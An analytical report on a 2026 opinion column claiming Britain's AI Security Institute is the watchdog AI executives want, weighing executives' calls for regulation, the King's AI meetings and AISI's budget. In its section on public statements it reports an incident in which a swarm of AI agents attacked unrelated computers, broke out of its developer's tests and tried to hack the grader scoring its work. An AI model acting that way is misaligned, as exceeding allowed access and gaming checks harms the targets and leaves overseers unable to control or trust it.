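# The September 2026 argument that Britain's AI Security Institute is the watchdog AI executives are asking for

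## The column's argument, the King's meeting and the institute

In September 2026, the Indian business newspaper *Mint* published an opinion column about who should oversee the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. It followed a meeting in Scotland between King Charles III and leaders of the AI industry. The column argued that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was already the overseer that American AI executives were asking governments for.

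The column argues that US AI executives are asking governments to regulate risky frontier systems, and that AISI tests such systems and is the best-funded agency doing so, at about £240 million. It concludes that the watchdog the executives want therefore exists. Searches did not find the column's text, author, headline or exact date, so this account is limited to those claims.

In May 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) had already written, in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, that AI lacked government oversight and that Britain was better placed than the United States to provide it. Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had by then agreed to give US officials early access to new models for national security testing. The *Mint* column makes a stronger claim than Olson's comparison of the two countries, because it treats Britain's institute as already filling that role.

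### What the terms mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The British definition, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives it, covers "highly capable general purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks" and that match or exceed what current models can do. Because the definition is relative, the frontier moves with every major release, and a tester needs access to each new leading model to stay useful.

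In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. The developer gives the tester access to a finished or nearly finished model. The tester sets it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network. The tester may also attack the model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful acts. Red-teaming means deliberately pushing a model into dangerous behaviour so that the developer can fix the weakness. The tester reports the findings to the developer, and someone then has to decide whether the model is fit to release.

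An evaluator and a regulator differ in who makes that decision. An evaluator tests models that developers let it examine and reports what it finds, but it cannot compel anyone to act, so the developer decides. A regulator has legal power to set or enforce requirements, which might include demanding a model for inspection or forbidding its release.

"Watchdog" can mean either a regulator or an evaluator. On 3 September 2026 the Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign, called for an independent AI watchdog in Britain. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that the group wanted a regulator with enforcement powers, including the power to block AI deployments and require audits. AISI is an evaluator, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies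 share their models. The column's conclusion is at least close to true if "watchdog" means a body that examines the most powerful models and reports on them, but it is false if the word means a body that can stop a release, however much funding AISI gets.

### The premises

The first two premises below come from the column. The conclusion also depends on the other three, whether or not the columnist stated them. Brackets show which later section discusses each premise.

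1. US AI executives are asking governments to regulate risky frontier systems. ("Public statements")
2. AISI tests such systems and is the best-funded agency doing so. ("Budget records" for the money, "Published tests" for the testing)
3. What the executives want is mainly testing. ("Public statements")
4. Companies will keep giving AISI their models. ("The record of access")
5. Testing without legal powers is enough. ("Laws and parliamentary evidence")

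Conclusion: the watchdog the executives seek already exists.

The two stated premises, that the executives ask for regulation and that AISI carries out tests, do not establish the conclusion on their own. A reader could accept both and still hold that testing is different from regulation. The argument therefore also needs premise 3, that the calls for regulation are, in practice, calls for a competent outsider to look at a model before release.

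That supposition has some support. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would review frontier models before deployment, which sounds a lot like AISI. But according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), he also wanted the body to coordinate industry action if serious risks emerged, and to operate under US government oversight. A British evaluator would not obviously meet either requirement.

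Premise 5 is about what safety requires, which may differ from what the executives want. If they want only testing, and testing is too weak to prevent serious harm, then they have their watchdog but the public still lacks one it can rely on. If they instead want a regulator, but testing would be enough, then the column's conclusion is wrong as stated. Its defender could reply that the executives are asking for more than anyone needs, which would be a respectable argument for AISI but wouldn't show that AISI is what they asked for.

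Rishi Sunak, who set AISI up as prime minister, has come close to stating premise 5 outright. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) reported a November 2025 interview in which he said, "The right thing to do here is not to regulate." His reason was that companies like OpenAI were working well with the security researchers in London who tested their models. His argument therefore depends on the companies continuing to cooperate, which is premise 4. If a company can withdraw whenever testing becomes inconvenient, its cooperation so far is weak support for leaving the arrangement voluntary.

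Premise 4 was already in some doubt before the column appeared. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report from earlier in September that Anthropic had not offered AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, then its latest large language model. Missing one model does not end an arrangement, but a tester without the newest model is not testing the frontier during that time.

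The funding claim in premise 2 matters less to the argument than its prominence suggests. Money pays for researchers and computing power, which affect the quality of AISI's tests, but it does not oblige a developer to hand over a model or give AISI a say over a release. AISI's world ranking for funding matters even less, because it does not determine whether AISI is an adequate watchdog. If the £240 million figure turned out to be wrong, or to cover several years of spending, the column would lose a striking detail but keep most of its argument. The argument would be weakened far more if premise 3 were false.

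### The King's meetings

The King convened the meeting on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, both attended. *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and the British government sent its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Anthropic also sent a representative. About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts discussions of public policy, facilitated the talks, according to *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026).

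Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that unchecked development of superintelligent AI risked human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay arguing that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, while President Trump dismissed the idea. Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that AI companies also appealed to governments at the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 to manage the technology together.

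In his opening speech, the King praised AI's capacity to improve and save life, particularly in medicine. He then said that the people who created these technologies were themselves "now increasingly warning" that AI could develop "darker capacities", and he spoke of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands. "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" he asked.

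The King's request to his guests was gentler than that question. Gioino reports that he asked them to consider which "fundamental principles" should guide AI's development, how to harness its benefits with safety at its heart, and how to build international cooperation and consensus. He named no country or company. "Means of control" could refer to a regulator, an evaluator such as AISI, or technical methods for keeping a system in check. A set of principles might lead to any of these but would not itself provide one.

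The executives' replies differed. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was a few years away. Friar called for joint work on safety. Huang repeated his view that individual companies are responsible for safe deployment and that a coordinated pause is not the answer. Stan noted that the executives did not publicly commit to any changes.

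Huang's remarks do not refute premise 1, that US AI executives want governments to regulate, because he was criticizing a coordinated pause and not regulation in general. But he places responsibility with the companies, so it is hard to count him among the executives asking for regulation. The premise looks safer as a claim about some executives, mainly at companies that build frontier models, than as a claim about the American industry.

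On 4 December 2026 the King brought technology leaders to Britain for the second time in three months, and together they unveiled principles for heading off AI's "existential risks", according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

### The AI Security Institute

AISI dates from November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and Britain announced what was then the AI Safety Institute. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the summit's main result as a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading AI companies to subject advanced models to safety tests before release. The institute's access to models therefore began with a promise rather than legislation. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The press release, which Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes, tied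 the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications", including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and enable crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A recruitment system that discriminates against applicants therefore falls outside its main work. This narrow remit matters less to the column's argument, which also concerns risky frontier systems rather than AI in general.

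The institute's place in government is less clear than its remit. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and within days appointed Narayan as Britain's first dedicated AI minister, a Cabinet-level post, according to the law firm TLT (2026). When AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, the institute's website still placed it within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. But the government had published Narayan's speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The second name suggests that ministers have merged the science department into a larger one and that the website is out of date, but it does not establish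 where AISI now sits. Either way, AISI is part of the government, whereas the Open Rights Group wants an independent watchdog. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. They rate AISI as highly effective but warn that its way of working, which centres on seeing the most advanced models before release, is under threat.

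## Public statements: what AI executives asked governments to do

AISI can be the watchdog AI executives want only if they want testing. Between June and early December 2026, their requests to governments ranged from no new rules to a legal power to stop a company from training a model.

### The events behind the appeals

Over the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into computers that nobody had told them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the most serious case, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. A swarm of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its work. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published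 an investigation in August.

The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). That is one executive's forecast, but the attacks did happen, and he wrote that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

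Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the agents broke out of OpenAI's own tests. This matters for the column because an outside test just before release may come too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still working on it.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei published his essay. Trent reports Coxon's claim that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

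### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published the essay on 12 September and set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. He stressed that slowing down did not mean halting training.

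Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to make other companies do the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. They would see far more of a company than a tester who receives only a finished model.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) treats independent monitoring by METR as quite different from bank supervision. The same objection applies to AISI, which has no penalties behind it either.

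In the September appeal, Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver, a request unrelated to testing. The waiver would let competitors discuss safety without breaking competition law. Governments would not have to join the talks.

Lawfare explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a narrow class outright, without considering the justification. A detailed pact among AI companies about when to release their products might fall into that class, and a court would then not consider its safety purpose.

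Lawyers disagree about how much the companies need an antitrust waiver. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In Europe a waiver is not available because, as Constantin notes, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

On 30 November Amodei went further. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five principles for American legislation and again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

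- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would carry out mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One possible form is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
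- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the testing principle, the government could stop a company from releasing a model commercially, or from training or using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He was asking for a regulator, which contradicts premise 3, the supposition that the executives mainly want testing. His reason was that a single company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. That reasoning also counts against relying on a voluntary tester, since the company that most needs inspection may decline it.

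The November essay came out after the *Mint* column, but Anthropic had already asked for legal duties in June, when it published a policy framework alongside an essay by Amodei. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likens the framework's testing regime to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days. Developers would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic proposed rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not choose the most lenient one.

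### Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Nadella

The column's best support is a request Altman made in June. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged Congress to reject a requirement for approval before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department. He was asking for an evaluator that cannot block releases, as AISI is, but he wanted the American government to run it.

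OpenAI's policy proposal of that month left a gap that AISI might help to fill. The Institute for Security and Technology complained that OpenAI had given far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure a model's danger. OpenAI also said comparatively little about where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. AISI's main work is measurement, so its methods would be useful to whoever had to implement such a system.

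In September Altman moved closer to Amodei's position. He called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised on 12 September that OpenAI would admit them too. Two days later he welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements" for frontier AI. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), he also said OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act. His September position goes beyond testing, but it does not contradict the one he took in June, because such a framework need not include approval before release.

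Altman also wrote that the industry's older safety policies had focused on the release of finished models and neglected what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, before any training run that it expects to raise capabilities significantly. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

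Hassabis, who had proposed his American review body in July, expressed sympathy with Amodei's essay in September. Musk posted only "Dario is right", an endorsement with no request to any government.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said companies should guard against an advanced model as they would against any powerful employee who might make mistakes, The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He also argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Companies can follow this advice on internal control without AISI or a regulator.

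### Huang's opposition

At Dumfries House Huang criticized only a coordinated pause. Two days earlier, at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco, he had opposed all new regulation. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, reported that he thought the market already exerts enough control and no new laws or rules are necessary. He called safety the top priority but said it was an engineering problem. He said companies with good testing facilities could manage the risks and could decline to release a product whose safety they had not confirmed. The day before, he and President Trump had agreed in a public telephone call that they opposed AI regulation.

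That makes him a clear exception to premise 1. He has a financial interest, because Nvidia makes the chips that most frontier models run on, and slower development could reduce its sales.

Huang told CBS News that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two remarks are compatible, since a company can slow its own work without a law. He seems to have held throughout that each company should judge for itself.

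### Which requests AISI could meet

The table sorts the requests by what they would require and compares them with AISI's position as an evaluator.

| Request | Who made or backed it | Could AISI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Largely. AISI tests finished models, but embedded evaluation would need much deeper access to companies. |
| Binding standards | Amodei; Altman, who welcomed federal requirements | No. AISI could offer test methods to those who write the standards. |
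| Approval before release, or a power to block it | Amodei; Altman opposed required approval in June | No. AISI cannot stop a release, although its findings could inform whoever decides. |
| Coordinated slowing | Amodei, with general support from Altman and Musk | No. AISI could help to check compliance if companies let it. |
| Antitrust relief | Amodei; Altman would not wait for it | No. Only American authorities can change how American antitrust law applies. |
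| International agreement | Amodei and Altman | No. AISI could help governments to agree on what to measure. |

Testing is the only request that AISI could largely meet by itself. It is also the one on which the executives agree most, and several of the other requests could not work without it. A regulator needs evidence before it can block a model, and companies that agree to slow down need someone to check that their rivals have too. So the column is right that AISI has something the executives want. But Premise 3 is that testing is the main thing they want, which fits Altman's position in June much better than Amodei's at any point in the period.

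Most of the requests went to the US government. When Amodei wrote in November of tests by "government agencies", he was describing American legislation. Congress could in theory let a British agency do some of the testing, but none of the executives proposed that.

### The White House accord

The companies' commitments are a useful check on their leaders' statements. On 29 September 2026, 12 days after the Dumfries House meeting, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

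On 3 December the White House set deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

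Under these terms the companies accepted oversight by their own staff and by auditors they hire, on a timetable announced by the White House, and neither arrangement requires AISI. An auditor who depends on a company for fees may hesitate to criticize it, a weakness that Anthropic's June plan for assigning evaluators would have addressed. Signing the accord is also weak evidence of support for regulation, since Nvidia signed it and Huang could accept a voluntary commitment while opposing any new law.

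The accord doesn't support the column, because the companies made their dated commitments on oversight to the White House. But it isn't a rejection of AISI either. American companies have obvious reasons to deal with their own government, and hiring an auditor doesn't prevent them from also sharing models with London.

On 16 November OpenAI took its first steps by signing agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the programme was a first stage, which remains possible.

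Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. It also delayed training its next model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may work on improving its successors. The training delay was a real commitment, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

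### Whose interests the appeals serve

Critics argue that the appeals benefit the companies that make them. Huang said that leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" must have ulterior reasons (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

Some believe the companies want to keep out rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug maker designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Its main example is open-source AI, which people can download and run themselves, and which might struggle to pass the tests he wants. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption for safety talks could be valuable to companies that want to compete less.

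Anthropic replies that its proposed duties would fall on developers whose models are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. That would spare most small companies, but not a well-funded newcomer or an open-source developer near the frontier. The objection therefore keeps some force, because even tests that are necessary for safety can favour the companies that can most easily afford them.

Companies might also benefit from delay. OpenAI's June proposal detailed how federal law would override state laws but left much of the testing system for others to build. If Congress overrode state laws first, companies could escape state rules well before effective federal ones existed. Amodei has answered this charge more fully than Altman. In his November essay, quoted at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum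 and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. A company that sought only protection from rules would be unlikely to ask for either.

The objection about reputation is aimed mainly at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf wrote elsewhere that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale. Trent went further and called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. A warning that a product may be catastrophically dangerous does advertise its power, and a company known for caution may appeal to customers and regulators.

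On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

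This criticism differs from Huang's, because many of the signers think the danger is real. They doubt that Anthropic will keep its promises when doing so becomes expensive. If they are right, the case for a regulator is stronger and the case for voluntary testing is weaker, because AISI's access also depends on promises.

Amodei answers that a careful company at the frontier can improve its rivals' safety practices. In his account, Anthropic adopts a practice, job candidates choose the company because of it, and rivals copy it to compete for staff. OpenAI's promise to match the embedded evaluators within a day is an example, although the later agreements were weaker than the promise. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The signers and Amodei therefore disagree less about whether Anthropic is racing than about whether its influence on rivals makes up for it.

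In September four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from executives' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

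Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so it isn't enough for the plaintiffs to show that several companies favoured the same policy. Altman's post might mean that OpenAI would slow down on its own, which a company may generally do, or that it would go ahead with a joint plan despite the legal risk. Amodei's request for permission to coordinate is just as ambiguous, because he may have made it before any coordination began. The suit at least shows that the waiver was a practical concern, whatever other advantages it offered.

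### What the statements can show about intent

The self-interest objection barely weakens premise 1, which is about what executives asked for. Their public statements are direct evidence of that. Amodei asked governments to regulate, whether from fear, ambition or both. A selfish motive would not make his proposals bad either, since a rule that helps Anthropic might also prevent a disaster.

Motive matters more for premise 3, about what the executives want, and for premise 4, about whether companies will keep sharing their models. Speeches are weaker evidence for these premises, because executives choose what to say with investors, staff, customers and courts in mind. Amodei's proposal that the government could block releases is stronger evidence than Musk's three words, because it is detailed and would bind Amodei's own company. Altman's pledge of employee-like access became weaker evidence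 once OpenAI had signed agreements that, in Mowshowitz's judgement, did not provide it.

AI companies risk little by making even a detailed request if the government is likely to refuse it. President Trump opposed new regulation throughout the autumn, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told *Newsweek* that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. The companies will then have to decide whether to support specific bills and penalties, and their lobbying will be better evidence of what they want than their September statements.

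## Budget records: whether the institute is the best-funded tester

The column's figure of £240 million is accurate, but it covers about four years. AISI's yearly budget is still several times that of its American counterpart, though this comparison alone does not show that it is the best-funded tester in the world.

### Where the £240 million comes from

The British government sets departmental budgets several years ahead in a spending review. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology a settlement that included £240 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) "to remain at the forefront of frontier AI research". The money was part of a package of more than £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The Treasury spread the package over the spending review period and gave no yearly split for AISI.

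That period could be three or four years. The new budgets began in 2026-27, and the Treasury set day-to-day spending up to 2028-29 and capital spending up to 2029-30. Barker (2025), in *Spending Review*, dates the £2 billion to the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, which would give AISI an average of £60 million a year. If AISI had to spend the same total within the three years of day-to-day budgets, the average would be £80 million.

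The AI Security Institute says on its website that its funding is £66 million per financial year. The page is undated and still names Adam Beaumont as interim director, so it is probably older than the November letter that de Zoete and Burnikell signed as directors. If £66 million was the budget before the new settlement began, the settlement's average of £60 million a year would be a small cut, and a larger one after inflation. If it is the current budget, four years at that rate would cost £264 million, £24 million more than the Treasury allocated. Either way, treating £240 million as a yearly budget would overstate AISI's resources three- or fourfold.

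AISI grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government gave £100 million in 2023. Together with the spending review money, that makes £340 million. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's government backing at £360 million in May 2026. This looks like a running total since 2023, but the newspaper didn't say what period it covered, and the £20 million difference is unexplained. Ministers promised all of these sums, but actual spending may differ, for instance if AISI hires more slowly than planned.

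The £240 million is also a plan Burnham's government inherited. The new government broke up DSIT within days of taking office. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the minister Ruth Anderson told peers that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, not the new business department. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. Anderson confirmed the £9.22 billion budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, but Computer Weekly reported no similar promise about AISI's money.

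### Staff, computing and grants

The New York Times reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees. DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026. AISI gives the same number for its technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the newspaper's figure is probably too low for the whole institute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the ratio of technical to support staff at AISI and similar organizations between 6:1 and 10:1, which would add roughly 10 to 17 people to 100 technical staff.

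Technical staff probably cost less than half of AISI's budget. IFP estimates that a technical employee of an American government tester costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. A hundred people at that rate would cost $35 million, or about £26 million. That is probably too high for AISI, because it assumes an average salary of about $195,000, which is roughly the most that AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders. The rest can go to computing, contractors, grants and support staff, but the Treasury did not specify the split.

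Some of AISI's computing is funded from outside the £240 million. It has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, through the national AI Research Resource and a supercomputer programme. The Treasury listed the expansion of the AI Research Resource as a separate item in the £2 billion package. AISI can therefore run larger tests than its own budget would pay for, although it shares these machines with other researchers.

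Grants have the opposite effect, because money AISI gives to outside researchers does not pay for its own tests. The institute says it can mobilize more than £15 million in grants. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under AISI for outside work on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, is distributing up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, according to a written answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A consortium funds that project, so AISI presumably provides only part of the money.

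### The American centre

AISI's closest counterpart is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks resemble AISI's. It brings AI specialists into government, develops tests and standards, evaluates new models and shares the results. It also examines Chinese models for back doors and propaganda.

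Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The congressional text that Federal Budget IQ quotes sets aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, so most of the $55 million goes to other teams. IFP puts the centre's resources at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

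The table converts pounds at about $1.33, the rate in the New York Times article.

| Body | Basis of the figure | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £240 million over four years | about $80 million |
| AISI | its own figure of £66 million | about $88 million |
| American centre | appropriation for fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million |
| American centre | appropriation plus one year's share of the loan | about $15 million |
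| American centre | budget request for fiscal 2027 | $27–28 million |

AISI therefore has five to nine times as much money per year as its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which matches the four-year average.

The gap may narrow, because NIST (2026) asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, though that would still leave the centre with about a third of AISI's money. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would authorize $20 million a year until 2032, but Congress would have to approve the money separately. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. If Congress funded the centre at that level, its budget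 would exceed AISI's.

IFP estimated that a minimal version of the centre, running basic tests on the most serious risks, would cost $26 million a year. A version able to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. The larger figure is close to AISI's budget, but this is only weak evidence that AISI's budget is the right size, because IFP checked its estimates against AISI's staffing. IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does.

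More money would not solve all of the centre's problems. ABC News reported in November 2026 that its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, that a successor had resigned after a few months, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more funding.

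### Other governments and independent testers

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia among the 2024 founders of an international network of such institutes. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, and the New York Times also counts India. Showing that AISI is the best-funded would require a yearly budget for each institute, counted in the same way, which the British and American figures do not provide.

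Even with those budgets, a ranking would be hard to interpret. The Logic reported that when Canada launched its institute in 2024, officials had not decided which risks it would check or whether it would ask to see models before release. Part of the institute's money was for research grants. The EU's AI Office enforces legislation as well as evaluating models, so its total budget would overstate what it spends on tests. Governments may also pay for testing out of security budgets. The United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to CEPA. The cost of that process may not be included in the centre's $10 million.

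The New York Times called AISI "one of" the world's best-funded government efforts of its kind, and the evidence supports no more than that. The column's stronger claim, that AISI is the best-funded, may well be true, since the United States is the obvious rival and spends much less, but a comparison of two countries cannot prove it.

The claim is weaker still if "tester" includes private organizations. METR, in Berkeley, specializes in testing whether models can act and copy themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, in London, specializes in testing whether they deceive people. Either could do deeper work in its specialty than AISI does, with a much smaller budget. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have safety teams, which can examine a model throughout its development. One of those teams may well have more money for testing than any government body. The column's claim was about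 agencies, though, so a better-funded company team would not make it false.

### The cost of testing one model

Spread over four years, £240 million is £60 million a year. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models in all, which is about 12 a year over the 29 months from its foundation in November 2023 to the end of March 2026. Dividing £60 million by 12 gives a rough figure of £5 million per model.

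Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords in the debate on DSIT's closure that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI in 2026. At that rate, they would spend AISI's yearly budget in a little over an hour. A developer with 1% of the total would spend £5 billion a year, more than 80 times as much as AISI.

The £5 million figure does not show what one test costs, because it divides future money by the number of past tests, and AISI may examine more models a year now than it did at first. The figure also counts the whole budget as spending on tests, although AISI pays for research, grants and advice to ministers too, and leaves out the shared computing. The tests also vary, and may range from a brief check to weeks of attention before and after a model's release.

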